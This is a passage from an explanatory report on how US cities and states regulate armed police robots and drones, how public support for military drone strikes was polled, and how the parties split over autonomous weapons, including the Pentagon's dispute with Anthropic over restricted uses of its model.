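AB 481 does not guarantee that a policy will say whether robots may use force, and when it doesn't, someone has to notice the omission. San Francisco's first draft listed authorised uses without addressing this, and Oakland's discussion of live rounds began with a question from Tu. In 2022, Tu suspected that most California departments had left room for robots to use force, often by not mentioning robots at all. She told The Intercept that Dallas and Oakland police were probably not the only ones to have considered the idea, but that Oakland's had done it "out loud with a committee".

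Oakland and San Francisco are also unusually liberal cities with experienced activists. The same rule may have much less effect in a suburb where nobody attends the hearing, and two well-known cases cannot show what happened across the rest of the state.

### Where disclosure rules fall short

Police can comply with AB 481 and still reveal little. San Francisco's draft policy left out 375 semi-automatic rifles because the chief classed them as standard-issue weapons. AFSC (2025) reports that some agencies count a rifle as used only when an officer fires it, so pointing it at someone goes unreported. It also reports that Los Angeles police leave out "deployment", which they define as displaying equipment in public. State agencies with police divisions must publish a policy but do not need an elected body to approve it.

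The law may also fail to cover some autonomous robots. Its first category covers "remotely piloted" vehicles, so an unarmed patrol robot that steers itself might fall outside it unless the local council adds it. Oakland's robot policy likewise covers only machines under direct human control.

Machines introduced without weapons attract less opposition. San Francisco's police used unarmed drones about 1,122 times between January and August 2025, under a separate policy that the board had approved. In California, arming them would require another vote. In a city without a disclosure law, police could add a weapon later without seeking approval, unless a state statute on armed drones forbade it.

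New York's police brought back robot dogs under a new mayor without a binding vote, even though public anger had forced them to give one up. The department had leased the first from Boston Dynamics and used it, unarmed, as a mobile camera. It ended the lease in April 2021 after residents and politicians objected to the robot's appearance at a public-housing building. Two years later, the new mayor, Eric Adams, announced that the robot dogs were coming back, and the city bought two for about $750,000. City law required police to publish policies on surveillance technology but gave the council no vote on them. In San Francisco, supervisors would have to vote for deadly robots again, on the record, to reverse the ban.

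In October 2022, while Oakland was still debating its policy, Boston Dynamics and five other companies published an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to review customers' plans where possible. A manufacturer's promise can reach cities that have no disclosure law, but this one was voluntary, and the signatories did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The letter also did not cover the robots at issue in California. Remotec, the Northrop Grumman company that made the bomb-disposal model used in Dallas and discussed in Oakland, did not sign it, and neither did any of the companies that made San Francisco's 17 robots.

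## How state legislatures regulate armed drones and robots

A state law applies to every police department in the state, unlike San Francisco's ban, which covers only one. In 2015, North Dakota's legislature started with a proposal to ban all weapons on police drones but passed a ban on lethal weapons only. Connecticut's legislature considered a similar ban in 2017, exempted the police shortly before a committee vote, and did not pass the bill.

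### North Dakota's 2015 drone law

Rick Becker, a Republican state representative from Bismarck, North Dakota, wanted to require police to get a warrant before using a drone to watch people. His first bill passed the House in 2013 but failed in the Senate. He tried again in January 2015 with HB 1328, whose 12 sponsors were all Republicans, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2015). Republicans also held both chambers and the governorship.

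Weapons were a small part of the bill. As introduced, it barred police from arming drones with lethal or nonlethal weapons, including firearms, pepper spray, bean bag guns, mace and sound-based weapons.

The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's minutes, *2015 House Judiciary HB 1328* (2015), show how the bill changed. The Grand Forks County sheriff and the North Dakota Peace Officers Association opposed it, mostly because of its warrant rules. Business and state officials worried that it would drive away the drone industry, since North Dakota had just won one of six federal test sites. The committee asked the police to redraft the bill. Bruce Burkett, the association's lobbyist, later told senators that 85% of the new language came from his side.

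The committee received the redraft as a three-page amendment on 18 February. Among dozens of small changes, it struck the words "or nonlethal" and the list of weapons, so that the bill barred only drones armed with "any lethal weapons". The House leadership wanted the bill out that day, and one member complained of seeing the amendment for the first time. The minutes record arguments about warrants, university research and the rush, but none about weapons. The committee approved the amended bill 9 to 4.

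Becker told KAXE's *North Dakota Law Aims To Set Parameters For Police Use Of Drones* (2015) that police lobbyists had offered not to actively oppose the bill if the committee accepted amendments, including the one allowing nonlethal weapons on drones. He let that amendment through to save the warrant requirement, WNIJ (2015) reported. The association's president said SWAT teams wanted to be able to use pepper spray or other nonlethal munitions against a barricaded suspect. Becker still told senators in March that there should be a "red line" against any weapon on a drone.

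The North Dakota House passed HB 1328 by 74 to 19 on 23 February. The Senate passed an amended version by 29 to 17 on 2 April, the House accepted it by 78 to 14 on 9 April, and the governor signed it on 15 April, according to the North Dakota Legislative Branch's *Bill Actions for HB 1328* (2015).

No earlier North Dakota law forbade weapons on police drones. The new law banned lethal weapons but not less-lethal ones, so police remained free to use those, as they already were in most of the country. Becker's bill as introduced would have banned both, but the amendment limited the ban to lethal weapons. Headlines that August, such as New Hampshire Public Radio's *North Dakota Legalizes Armed Police Drones* (2015), wrongly gave the impression that the state had lifted a ban.

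### Two failed attempts to restore the ban

Becker tried again in 2017 with HB 1167, which would have extended the ban to less-lethal weapons and let people sue over violations. Burkett objected to the lawsuits, but he also said that he was against weapons on drones and that the extended ban would have very little effect on police, according to testimony in the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2017 House Judiciary HB 1167* (2017). The committee could have dropped the section on lawsuits and kept the ban, but it voted 9 to 4 to recommend rejecting the whole bill. The House rejected it by 56 to 36 on 21 February, according to Open States' *HB 1167* (2017).

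The 2019 version of the bill left out the lawsuits and still did worse than the earlier one. This time the North Dakota Association of Counties, speaking for sheriffs, opposed the weapons ban itself and argued that tear gas could help in dangerous situations. Becker pointed out that the legislature could get the same result by deleting the word "lethal" from the existing law.

The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2019 House Judiciary HB 1231* (2019) records members trying to work out what "weapon" would mean if a proposed deletion were made. Becker said it included tear gas. Another supporter of the deletion thought it did not, and a third member noted that the state's definition of a dangerous weapon excludes aerosols of CS, a common tear gas. The motion failed on a voice vote, and the committee voted 8 to 6 against the bill. The full House rejected it 70 to 20 (Open States' *HB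 1231* (2019)).

The Dakota Access Pipeline protests of 2016 and 2017 came up in both debates. Becker thought officers on the ground would judge a crowd better than a pilot at a distance would. One opponent thought dropping tear gas or smoke from a drone could be a good way to deter a crowd.

### North Dakota's 2025 rules for robots

In 2025, Representative Jared Hendrix proposed a bill to stop police from using drones or robots for tasks such as arrests and hostage negotiations. Police opposed it. The House committee rewrote the bill to extend the drone law to robots, which would have banned all lethal weapons on police robots. The House passed that version 91 to 0 on 12 February.

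The ban in the House version of North Dakota's HB 1613 lasted until the bill reached the Senate. Cass County Sheriff Jesse Jahner explained that the regional bomb squad's robot uses a "disruptor cannon" to disable explosives. Because the cannon counts as a lethal weapon, the House version might have required officers to handle bombs themselves. Jahner also read the bill's definition of "robot" as broad enough to cover body cameras. Senators adopted a narrower definition almost word for word from TechND, a technology industry group. According to the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Judiciary HB 1613* (2025), groups that had opposed the bill agreed to the changes.

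The Senate also replaced the ban on lethal robots with a conditional permission. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) sets these rules:

- A robot may use a lethal weapon only if a human controls the weapon remotely and it cannot activate by itself.
- The purpose must be to neutralise a dangerous object, or to prevent imminent death or serious injury where an officer could lawfully use lethal force.
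- Drones still may not carry lethal weapons.
- Drones and robots may both use less-than-lethal weapons under remote control.
- A department must first adopt a policy that names who can authorise force.

The Senate passed this version 46 to 0. On 21 April the House accepted it 91 to 0, the same vote by which it had passed a ban on lethal robots ten weeks earlier. The governor signed it on 28 April, according to Open States' *HB 1613* (2025).

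These rules would probably allow a robot attack like the one in Dallas, and their limits on lethal force may not even apply to it. The law defines a robot as a machine that works at least partly without real-time human control, which arguably excludes an ordinary bomb-disposal robot steered throughout by an officer. Senators narrowed the definition to protect everyday equipment, but they may also have exempted the only type of robot that American police have used to kill.

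### Connecticut's exemption for police

A Connecticut legislative committee was already worried about armed drones when a Clinton resident fitted one with a firearm and a flamethrower, according to the Connecticut House Democrats' *PRI Committee Endorses Drones Bill*. The committee backed a bill to limit weapons on both civilian and police drones. In 2016 the House passed a drone bill by 131 to 14, but it did not become law (LegiScan's *CT HB05274* (2016)).

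HB 7260 followed in 2017. It began as a complete ban on armed drones, but members amended it to exempt the police just before the Judiciary Committee voted (Goldberg, 2017, *Connecticut may become first U.S. state to allow deadly police drones*). The committee approved it 34 to 7 on 29 March.

The police exemption covered lethal weapons as well as tear gas. According to an analysis by OLR, the legislature's research office, anyone else who armed a drone would have faced up to ten years in prison. Police could have flown armed drones with a warrant or written consent, in an emergency, or for training. The state's police training council would have written a model policy for their use.

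The bill then went to the Public Safety and Security Committee, where it failed on 1 May. The ACLU of Connecticut (2017) announced that the committee had voted it down, but LegiScan's *CT HB07260* (2017) lists "No Action" for that day, and the Associated Press (2017) reported that the committee had held the bill. According to Lillian's *Police Drone Weaponization Bill Essentially Gets the Axe in Connecticut* (2017), co-chairman Joe Verrengia said the committee had failed to agree because there were "just so many questions".

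Democrats held the governorship and the House, and the Senate was evenly split. Opponents of the bill said some members of both parties had doubts about it. Because the ban on civilians and the permission for police were in the same bill, neither became law when it failed. In 2025 two committees approved another proposal, the Connecticut General Assembly's *HB 6861* (2025), to prohibit putting a "deadly weapon" on a drone.

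### Bans on every weapon

Some states had already banned less-lethal weapons on police drones. In 2015 the Grand Forks Herald counted seven states with some ban on armed drones. North Dakota's ban distinguished between lethal and less-lethal weapons, but those in Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin did not.

Both parties passed these bans. Democrats controlled Oregon's government when it passed its drone law in 2013, and Republicans controlled Wisconsin's and North Carolina's when those states acted in 2014. All three states acted before the Dallas attack and Axon's 2022 proposal for Taser drones in schools. Few police departments owned a drone then, so legislators could ban weapons on drones without taking away anything police were using.

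In 2023 two Massachusetts Democrats, Senator Michael Moore and Representative Lindsay Sabadosa, proposed a ban on making, selling or operating armed robots as well as armed drones. Their definition of a weapon included stun guns and chemical irritants. The bill made exceptions for military contractors and for tasks such as bomb disposal, but had no general exemption for police. Boston Dynamics, which had already promised not to arm its robots, supported the bill, as did the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts. A ban would hold the company's competitors to the same rule. Democrats had large majorities in both chambers, but the bill did not become law in that session.

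### Armed drones for schools

Companies are now offering schools the type of weapon that North Dakota did not ban. Campus Guardian Angel proposes to keep drones in school buildings, and its pilots would fly them remotely at an attacker. The drones could fire pepper rounds or ram the attacker. In 2025 the Florida and Georgia legislatures each set aside about half a million dollars for trials.

Police who favour drones stress speed and officer safety. In written testimony on North Dakota's 2025 bill, Grand Forks police chief Jason Freedman listed a school shooting among the emergencies where getting a drone or robot in quickly would be critical. He was arguing against warrant requirements rather than for weapons, but a company selling armed drones makes much the same case. Parents who remember that police waited 70 minutes at Uvalde have reason to want a faster response.

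Civil-liberties groups worry about accuracy and weapons becoming routine. Jennifer Cook of the ACLU of North Dakota told legislators in 2017 that "distance equals inaccuracy", and that less-lethal weapons used on a large crowd could cause panic. The same could happen in a corridor full of fleeing children. The label "less-lethal" can also mislead. WNIJ reported that police Tasers had killed at least 39 people in the United States by late August 2015, and Becker told his colleagues that there was "no such thing as non-lethal". North Dakota's definition of a less-than-lethal weapon assumes a properly trained user but does not mention the age or health of the person it hits.

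State laws on police drones may not cover private companies that fly armed drones for schools. North Dakota's limits on weapons apply to what a law enforcement agency authorises, so they might not apply to a private pilot working for a school district. A failed Connecticut bill would have restricted companies more than police. It banned releasing tear gas or a similar agent from a drone and exempted only police, so a company pilot who used pepper spray on a gunman could have faced a felony charge.

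### Three choices in the wording

Legislators who regulate armed drones and robots have to decide what counts as a weapon. A North Dakota committee spent much of a meeting on whether tear gas counted. In Connecticut, a "deadly weapon" meant mainly guns, knives and clubs, so the drafters of the 2017 bill had to add tear gas and explosives by name. A ban without such a list can unintentionally allow pepper spray.

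Legislatures also have to decide whether to exempt police from a ban on armed drones, which would leave police as the only ones allowed to use them. The exemption may reduce police opposition, but it also makes the bill easy for opponents to describe, as the headlines about Connecticut's "deadly police drones" showed.

Legislators must also decide whether to write separate rules for less-lethal force. Separate rules let them vote against killing by drone while still allowing police to equip drones with tear gas and Tasers. Becker's warrant rule passed in 2015 because of that compromise, and ten years later the law explicitly permitted less-lethal force.

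| State | Weapons covered | Police exempt | Less-lethal treated separately | Party in control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, 2015 and 2025 | Lethal ones on drones; on robots, with exceptions | No | Yes | Republican | Law |
| Connecticut, 2017 | Guns, explosives, tear gas | Yes | No | Democratic, with a tied Senate | Stalled in committee |
| Massachusetts, 2023 | Lethal and less-lethal | Only for tasks such as bomb disposal | No | Democratic | Not passed that session |
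| Oregon, 2013 | Lethal and less-lethal | No | No | Democratic | Law |
| Wisconsin, 2014 | Lethal and less-lethal | No | No | Republican | Law |
| North Carolina, 2014 | Lethal and less-lethal | No | No | Republican | Law |

The entries for Oregon, Wisconsin and North Carolina follow the Herald's 2015 count, and legislators may have changed those laws since.

### Party control or police lobbying

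Party control does not predict these results well. Both parties passed full bans, and the most permissive bill came from Connecticut, where Democrats held the governorship and the House. In North Dakota, Republicans wrote the strict proposals and other Republicans voted them down.

North Dakota's record fits the position of the police better. Police groups opposed Becker's bills in 2013, 2017 and 2019, and all three failed. They stopped opposing the 2015 bill after it was redrafted, and it passed. In 2025 they objected until the Senate rewrote the bill, which then passed with no votes against it.

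The University of North Dakota also objected in 2015, and the committee met its demands on drone research, so the university's change of position may have won some of the votes. The 2017 vote is even harder to attribute to lobbying, since Burkett, the police lobbyist, had said he could live with the ban on less-lethal weapons. Some legislators seem to have been more protective of police options than he was.

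Outside North Dakota, the pattern is weaker. Connecticut's bill gave police an exemption and still stalled. Six states had banned less-lethal weapons on drones by 2015, so police groups there either did not fight the bans or lost. There is even less evidence that the less-lethal label predicts outcomes, because only North Dakota's legislature is known to have used it to settle a dispute.

This evidence comes from only six states. Five of the bills came from one legislature, and four of those had the same sponsor. With so few cases, one more state could change the conclusion. Police lobbying explains North Dakota's votes better than party does, but nobody has checked whether this is also true in the other states that have considered such bills.

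## Why armed military drones kept public support

While state legislators debated police drones that had rarely been used, most Americans approved of the US military and the CIA killing people abroad with remote-controlled drones. When Pew polled Americans from 2012 to 2015 about strikes it described as aimed at extremists in distant countries, between 55% and 62% backed them. Support was much lower when pollsters asked about a strike on an American citizen, and lower still when they asked about a strike on American soil. Drones are popular partly because they keep their crews out of danger, but in experiments this affected support less than whom people thought the missiles would kill.

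### Approval from 2012 to 2015

The United States first tried to kill someone with a Predator drone in October 2001, then extended the strikes to Yemen in 2002 and Pakistan in 2004. Zenko's *U.S. Public Opinion on Drone Strikes* dates the first polls on the tactic to 2011. By then the campaign in Pakistan had passed its 2010 peak of roughly 122 strikes (Walsh and Schulzke, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, 2018). There are therefore no polls from the years in which presidents of both parties built up the programme.

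Pew Research Center asked four times whether people approved of American "missile strikes from pilotless aircraft called drones" against extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. The results below come from its report *Public Continues to Back U.S. Drone Attacks* (2015).

| Pew poll | Approve | Disapprove | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| June–July 2012 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
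| February 2013 | 56% | 26% | 18% |
| May 2015 | 58% | 35% | 7% |

The April 2012 figure comes from a separate Pew project on global attitudes, so part of the drop that summer may reflect the change of survey. Disapproval seems to have jumped nine points between 2013 and 2015, but an unusually large share of people gave no answer in February 2013. Disapproval in 2015 was only one point higher than in July 2012.

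Gallup's poll of 20 and 21 March 2013 shows how much depended on the target. Gallup asked whether the government should use drones to "launch airstrikes in other countries against suspected terrorists", then changed the target's citizenship and location. Davis and Newport (2013), in *In U.S., 65% Support Drone Attacks on Terrorists Abroad*, report these results:

| Target in Gallup's question | Should use drones |
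|---|---|
| Suspected terrorists in other countries | 65% |
| US citizens living abroad who are suspected terrorists | 41% |
| Suspected terrorists living in the United States | 25% |
| US citizens living in the United States who are suspected terrorists | 13% |

Support for strikes on suspected terrorists abroad was 24 points lower when the suspects were American citizens. It was 40 points lower when the strikes were in the United States, so location mattered more than citizenship. Gallup did not ask respondents why. One likely reason is that police can arrest a suspect in Ohio, while a suspect in a remote part of Yemen may be out of reach. Another is that Americans can imagine being near a strike at home, as San Francisco residents could when their police asked for a deadly robot.

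The word "suspected" in Gallup's question may also matter. In an Associated Press poll two years later, 74% of respondents accepted strikes even if some of the targets were American members of terrorist groups. The AP question presented the targets' guilt as settled, while Gallup's left it open. The AP also asked it only of people who had not opposed drone strikes in the previous question.

### No American crew at risk

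The simplest explanation for drones' popularity is that flying them doesn't put American pilots at risk. In 1995, enemy forces in Bosnia shot down an American pilot, Scott O'Grady, whose six days in hiding and rescue became a major news story. The Predator they shot down that August received much less attention.

Critics argue that drones create a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else will bear the consequences. In their view, voters who never see their own troops killed will stop restraining presidents who want to use force.

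Walsh and Schulzke tested the idea by giving Americans a mock news story about al Qaeda training camps in Yemen. A random third read that the United States would attack with drones, putting no American personnel at risk. Others read about crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Everyone rated the plan on a seven-point scale from "definitely do not carry out attack" to "definitely carry out attack". The researchers ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 adults and again on 1,202 people from an online labour market.

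Respondents modestly preferred drones to ground troops. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the strongest support were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. For example, if half of those reading about drones had given that answer, about 42% of those reading about paratroopers would have. Support did not differ reliably between drones and crewed aircraft. American pilots have seldom died in recent wars, so people may already think of bombing as safe for the crew.

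The respondents expected far more American casualties from a ground attack. They did not expect drones to succeed more often or kill fewer civilians than the other two methods, so troop safety is the most likely reason for the preference. This is surprising because officials had defended drones for years as unusually precise.

Another experiment tested moral hazard directly. Respondents read that American forces might help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. Half read that alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis or flying in more Iraqi soldiers, would probably work, and the rest read that they probably wouldn't. Good alternatives cut support by 10 to 20 points whether the attack used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. If drones had made people careless about war, good alternatives should have reduced support less among those who read about drones.

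That is good evidence against the strong version of the argument, but the alternatives still involved armed force, carried out by Iraqis. The experiment does not show that people would choose negotiation over a drone strike. It also does not test politicians, who may find a strike easier to order when no crew can be captured.

### Distance and secrecy

For years the CIA refused to confirm or deny that its drone programme existed. *Explaining Divergent Attitudes Toward Lethal Drone Strikes* (Ceccoli and Bing, 2015) describes the strikes as an issue of relatively low salience with considerable support in both parties. In Gallup's March 2013 poll, 49% of Americans were following news about drones closely, compared with an average of 61% for the more than 200 news events Gallup had measured this way.

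Low public attention probably helped the programme escape pressure, but it is less clear that it produced approval. Gallup found that people who followed the news closely were more likely to support strikes in all four situations it asked about, partly because the others more often had no opinion. In a February 2013 poll that Zenko cites, 65% supported the CIA's strikes and 75% supported the military's, although the CIA's were more secret.

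Public approval of drone strikes did not fall when the government became more open about them. In May 2013, the Obama administration disclosed that drones had killed four Americans, including the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011 (Pew Research Center, 2013). Approval in Pew's next poll, two years later, was two points higher than before the disclosure. The main effect of secrecy may have been to leave officials to describe the dead, since reporters could rarely reach the strike sites.

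### Calling the targets terrorists

Pollsters described the targets as terrorists or extremists in nearly every poll. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, suspected that this wording raised approval. But American operators did not always know whom they were killing. From 2008, new rules for strikes in Pakistan let them attack groups of armed men who behaved like militants, without identifying anyone by name.

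Kreps ran a survey experiment that varied what people read about those killed in drone strikes and about the strikes' legal authority. Kreps explained on Good Authority that about 52% of people supported the strikes when given no extra information. Support fell to 27–29% when people read doubts about whether the targets were combatants or read about harm to civilians. Doubts about legal authority made no reliable difference.

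The added wording was strong, with one version telling people that strikes had "often caused a number of civilian casualties" and that the true toll might be higher than reported, according to Just Security's *American Support for Drone Strikes Plummets When Innocent US Civilians Killed*. A reply on the same site objected that civilian deaths were no longer typical, and predicted that support would rise if people knew this and understood the law better.

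Kreps's question emphasized civilian casualties, which standard polls leave out. Walsh and Schulzke cite figures from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that put civilians at between 11% and 39% of casualties in Pakistan, a range compatible with either description of the strikes. The support of a well-informed public probably lies somewhere between the two poll results, so such a public might not have given drone strikes the majority that polls usually found.

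Walsh and Schulzke also found that the purpose of an attack mattered more than the weapon. Counterterrorism attacks had more support than attacks meant to restrain a hostile state, change a government or protect foreign civilians, whichever type of force the United States used. The drone programme's public support therefore came from its counterterrorism mission as well as its technology.

Later work suggests that even neutral details about a target can reduce support. In two studies of drone strikes, Lushenko and colleagues found that approval was highest among people who read nothing about the target's skin colour, sex or location.

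### Legal criticism against claims of success

Kreps and Wallace then surveyed about 2,000 American adults in September 2013 to find out which critics and arguments could change people's minds. Some read an argument from the Joint Chiefs of Staff in favour of the strikes, while others read criticism from the United Nations or Human Rights Watch. The arguments were about military effectiveness, other countries' sovereignty or the protection of civilians.

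The Joint Chiefs' arguments hardly changed public approval of drone strikes, perhaps because most people had already heard them. Criticism that the strikes violated sovereignty or failed to protect civilians lowered approval by 6 to 8 points. Criticism of the strikes' effectiveness had about half that effect, according to OpenGlobalRights' *International law and US public support for drone strikes*.

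The result seems to conflict with Kreps's earlier finding that doubts about legal authority made little difference. But the later experiment named a critic and described a specific violation, and its large sample made small effects easier to detect. A drop of 6 to 8 points would have narrowed the majority in Pew's polls without clearly reversing it. A reply on openDemocracy pointed out that the experiment left out the risk to American troops and did not compare drones with other options. Someone who dislikes a strike's legal basis may still prefer it to sending soldiers.

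### Rand Paul's filibuster

During these years the leaders of both parties mostly supported drones, so voters heard few prominent politicians oppose them. The main exception came in March 2013, when Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, spoke for almost 13 hours to delay a vote on Barack Obama's nominee to lead the CIA. Paul wanted the administration to say whether the president could use a drone to kill an American on American soil.

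After Senator Rand Paul's filibuster, Attorney General Eric Holder wrote that the president had no authority to kill an American on U.S. soil who was not engaged in combat. Holder had given much the same answer at a Senate hearing shortly before the filibuster began, according to the fact-checking article *Rand Paul Exaggerates His Filibuster ‘Victory’* (2013).

Several writers credited Paul with changing public opinion. Slate (2013) compared a 2012 poll, in which 65% supported strikes on American terrorist suspects abroad and 26% opposed them, with Gallup's figures of 41% and 52% two weeks after his speech. That would be a 50-point drop in net support. But Zenko's list of questions shows that the 2012 pollsters, the Washington Post and ABC News, asked about American targets only if respondents had just approved of drone strikes. People who have just said yes may find it awkward to say no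 to the next question.

Business Insider's *Since Rand Paul's Historic Filibuster, There Has Been A Dramatic Shift* (2013) compared Gallup's results with a poll released two days before the filibuster. Davis and Newport explain why a Fox News poll from around that time found more support for strikes on American soil than Gallup did. Fox asked about foreign terrorists first, which may have made people more willing to approve of strikes in the questions that followed. Gallup avoided this by asking half its sample about strikes at home and the other half about strikes abroad.

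The best available comparison for Republicans concerns strikes abroad. Before the speech, 68% of them approved, according to Pew Research Center's *Continued Support for U.S. Drone Strikes* (2013), and two years later 74% did. Both samples of Republicans were so small that the rise could be chance, but there is no sign of a fall. Two weeks after a Republican had made drones a national story, Gallup also found Republicans more supportive than Democrats or independents in all four situations.

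Paul did improve his own standing among Republicans. The share of likely Republican voters with a favourable view of him rose from 58% to 67% in less than a month, according to Rasmussen Reports' *GOP Voters Give Rand Paul Much Higher Marks Than McCain, Graham* (2013). In a YouGov poll for HuffPost, 62% of Republicans called the filibuster a good way to make an important point, but only 14% of Democrats agreed.

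Rand Paul's speech was a weak test of whether voters follow political leaders. Senior Republicans such as John McCain and Lindsey Graham criticised it, so Republican voters heard conflicting signals. Paul was also talking about strikes at home, which few people in either party wanted, so his supporters could applaud the speech and still approve of strikes in Pakistan. No pollster asked the same question about strikes at home before and after the speech. The reporter David Weigel told WNYC Studios that congressional Republicans made no move to legislate afterwards.

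### Support under each party's president

In Pew's 2015 poll, 74% of Republicans approved of Obama's drone strikes, compared with 52% of Democrats, so voters were not simply following their own president. Liberal Democrats were almost evenly split. Pew's four polls were all taken during Obama's presidency, so they cannot show whether Democrats would have approved even less under a Republican.

A comparison outside the drone programme suggests that the president's party can matter a great deal, at least to Republicans. In 2013, 22% of Republicans favoured Obama's proposed missile strikes on Syria, and in 2017, 86% favoured the strikes Donald Trump carried out there. Democratic support was 38% under Obama and 37% under Trump, according to The New Republic. Some of the Republican change may be because Trump's strikes had already happened, but that is unlikely to explain the whole 64-point rise.

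Since September 2025, the Trump administration has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that it suspects of carrying drugs. Pollsters have asked about the strikes as military attacks, without specifying drones, and the wording of their questions has varied widely.

| Poll | What the question described | Support | Oppose | Republicans in support | Democrats in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
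| Harvard CAPS/Harris, autumn 2025 | Destroying boats that smuggle drugs | 71% | Not given | 89% | 56% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November 2025 | Killing suspected traffickers without a judge or court | 29% | 51% | 58% | 8% |
| Economist/YouGov, December 2025 | Attacking boats with suspected smugglers in international waters | 48% | 41% | 86% | 19% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, December 2025 | Strikes without a judge or court first authorising them | 34% | 48% | 67% | 9% |

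*Over 70 Percent of Americans Back Trump's Strikes on Drug-Smuggling Boats* (Washington Free Beacon) reports the highest figure, from a poll question that described the boats as smugglers' boats. *Just 29% of Americans support US military killing drug suspects* (Reuters, 2025) reports a poll whose question called the targets suspects and mentioned that no court was involved. *Majority of Americans oppose military strikes on alleged drug boats, poll shows* (Washington Examiner) gives that poll's results by party. The December figures are from YouGov (2025) and Reuters reporter Zengerle.

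This resembles Kreps's result, but these are separate polls, and opinion may also have changed between them. Democrats, for instance, had more time before November to hear their leaders condemn the strikes. Two polls for which the table gives no party figures fit the same pattern. In Task & Purpose's *62% of Americans support military action against suspected drug traffickers, survey finds* (2025), the question did not mention a court. Responsible Statecraft reported that when the Institute for Global Affairs specified that Congress had not authorised attacks on cartels, 44% were in favour and 42% against.

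The gap between the parties was 22 points on drone strikes in 2015 and 67 points on boat strikes in the YouGov poll. Republicans tend to be more willing to use force, and under Trump party loyalty also pushes them to approve of strikes. Under Obama, party loyalty pushed Republicans against strikes and Democrats toward them, which may be why drone strikes kept majority support in both parties.

Loyalty is not the only possible explanation. Congress authorised the use of force after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Democrats in Congress told The Washington Times (2025) that this covered Obama's strikes, and that the boat strikes have no such authorisation. People may also see drug smugglers as a different sort of enemy from al Qaeda.

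The 2026 Iran war suggests that attacking from the air does not guarantee public approval. In AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran* (2026), 62% opposed sending ground troops. Fewer opposed air strikes on military targets or on Iranian leaders, but only about a third supported them. The poll did not ask about drones. Respondents ranked the options much as Walsh and Schulzke's had, but supported all of them far less.

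### Whether civilian deaths moved opinion or law

Most people who approved of drone strikes knew that civilians might die. In Pew's 2013 poll, 42% of supporters were very concerned that the strikes endangered innocent people. Concern and approval coexisted for years, but a question that emphasised civilian deaths could halve support. People seem to give such deaths much more weight when a question focuses on them.

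An actual case had less visible effect on public support. In April 2015 the US government revealed that a strike on an al Qaeda compound had killed two Western hostages, one of them American. In an Associated Press poll soon afterwards, 60% of Americans favoured drone strikes on terrorist groups, and 47% found them acceptable even if innocent Americans might die. Pew found 58% approval the next month. The AP poll did not include a question about foreign civilians, who made up nearly all the innocent people killed.

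A 2019 survey asked about civilians without giving their nationality. YouGov told 2,000 American adults, and another 1,000 people who had voted for Trump in the 2016 primaries, that air strikes protected American lives but also killed some civilians. Almost two-thirds of the general sample agreed that the United States should not use air strikes "if it means killing innocent civilians", compared with 26% of the Trump voters, according to OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don’t support airstrikes that kill civilians*. The word "innocent" makes that statement easy to agree with, so the figure probably overstates opposition to the actual strikes.

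The same survey was a better test of elite cues than the filibuster because it assigned the messages at random. Trump voters were 12 points more likely to oppose such strikes after reading that military leaders argued against them. Criticism from American human rights organisations moved them by 4 points.

In one of the best-known drone errors, on 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a crew fired at a car that commanders believed was carrying a bomb and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, admitted in September that it had been a mistake, and decided in December not to punish anyone.

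Walsh and Schulzke's work would predict anger over a case like the Kabul strike. In one of their experiments, people who had read that a weapon was accurate regretted civilian deaths more than people who had expected an imprecise one, although the outcome was identical. Whether Kabul had that effect is unknown, because no pollster seems to have asked Americans the same question about drone strikes shortly before and after it.

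The United States changed some of its rules. In 2012 the Obama administration tightened the conditions for strikes in Pakistan, mainly in response to criticism from Pakistani parties and groups. Strikes there had already fallen from 119 in 2010 to 73 in 2011, so the new rules cannot explain the whole decline. A year after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and in December 2022 Congress passed a law providing for a new centre for that work. None of these changes required Congress to approve a strike.

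## How American parties divided over autonomous weapons

Republican and Democratic voters agree, in almost equal numbers, that a human should decide whether a weapon kills. They differ over whether the United States should field AI-controlled weapons and, most of all, over whether the government may force a company to supply the AI. That last question became urgent in early 2026, when the Pentagon punished the AI company Anthropic for refusing two uses of its model. Republican senators accepted rules on autonomous weapons that Democrats had written, but Democrats then blocked the bill containing those rules for reasons unrelated to them.

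### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its model for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. On 25 February 2026 the department was still making what Morning Consult's polling memo *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) calls "threats and ultimatums". The poll asked about two ways to pressure the company. The government could use emergency laws to compel it to comply, or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose military systems to sabotage or spying.

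The Pentagon then barred use of Anthropic's model and designated the company a supply-chain risk because of its two refusals, according to Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A group of former defence and intelligence officials from both parties wrote to Congress asking it to investigate the designation.

Anthropic's terms were stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows autonomous weapons that senior officials approve. Anthropic and the Pentagon could therefore disagree about who sets the limit even if the Pentagon had no immediate plan for such a weapon. Morning Consult asked respondents whether private AI companies should be allowed to ban uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or should have to give the military full access for national security.

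A company's refusal, like the robot makers' 2022 promise not to arm their machines, covers only its own products, and the Pentagon can look for another supplier. The penalty for refusing may influence other suppliers, since they can see the consequences.

### What Democrats and Republicans told pollsters

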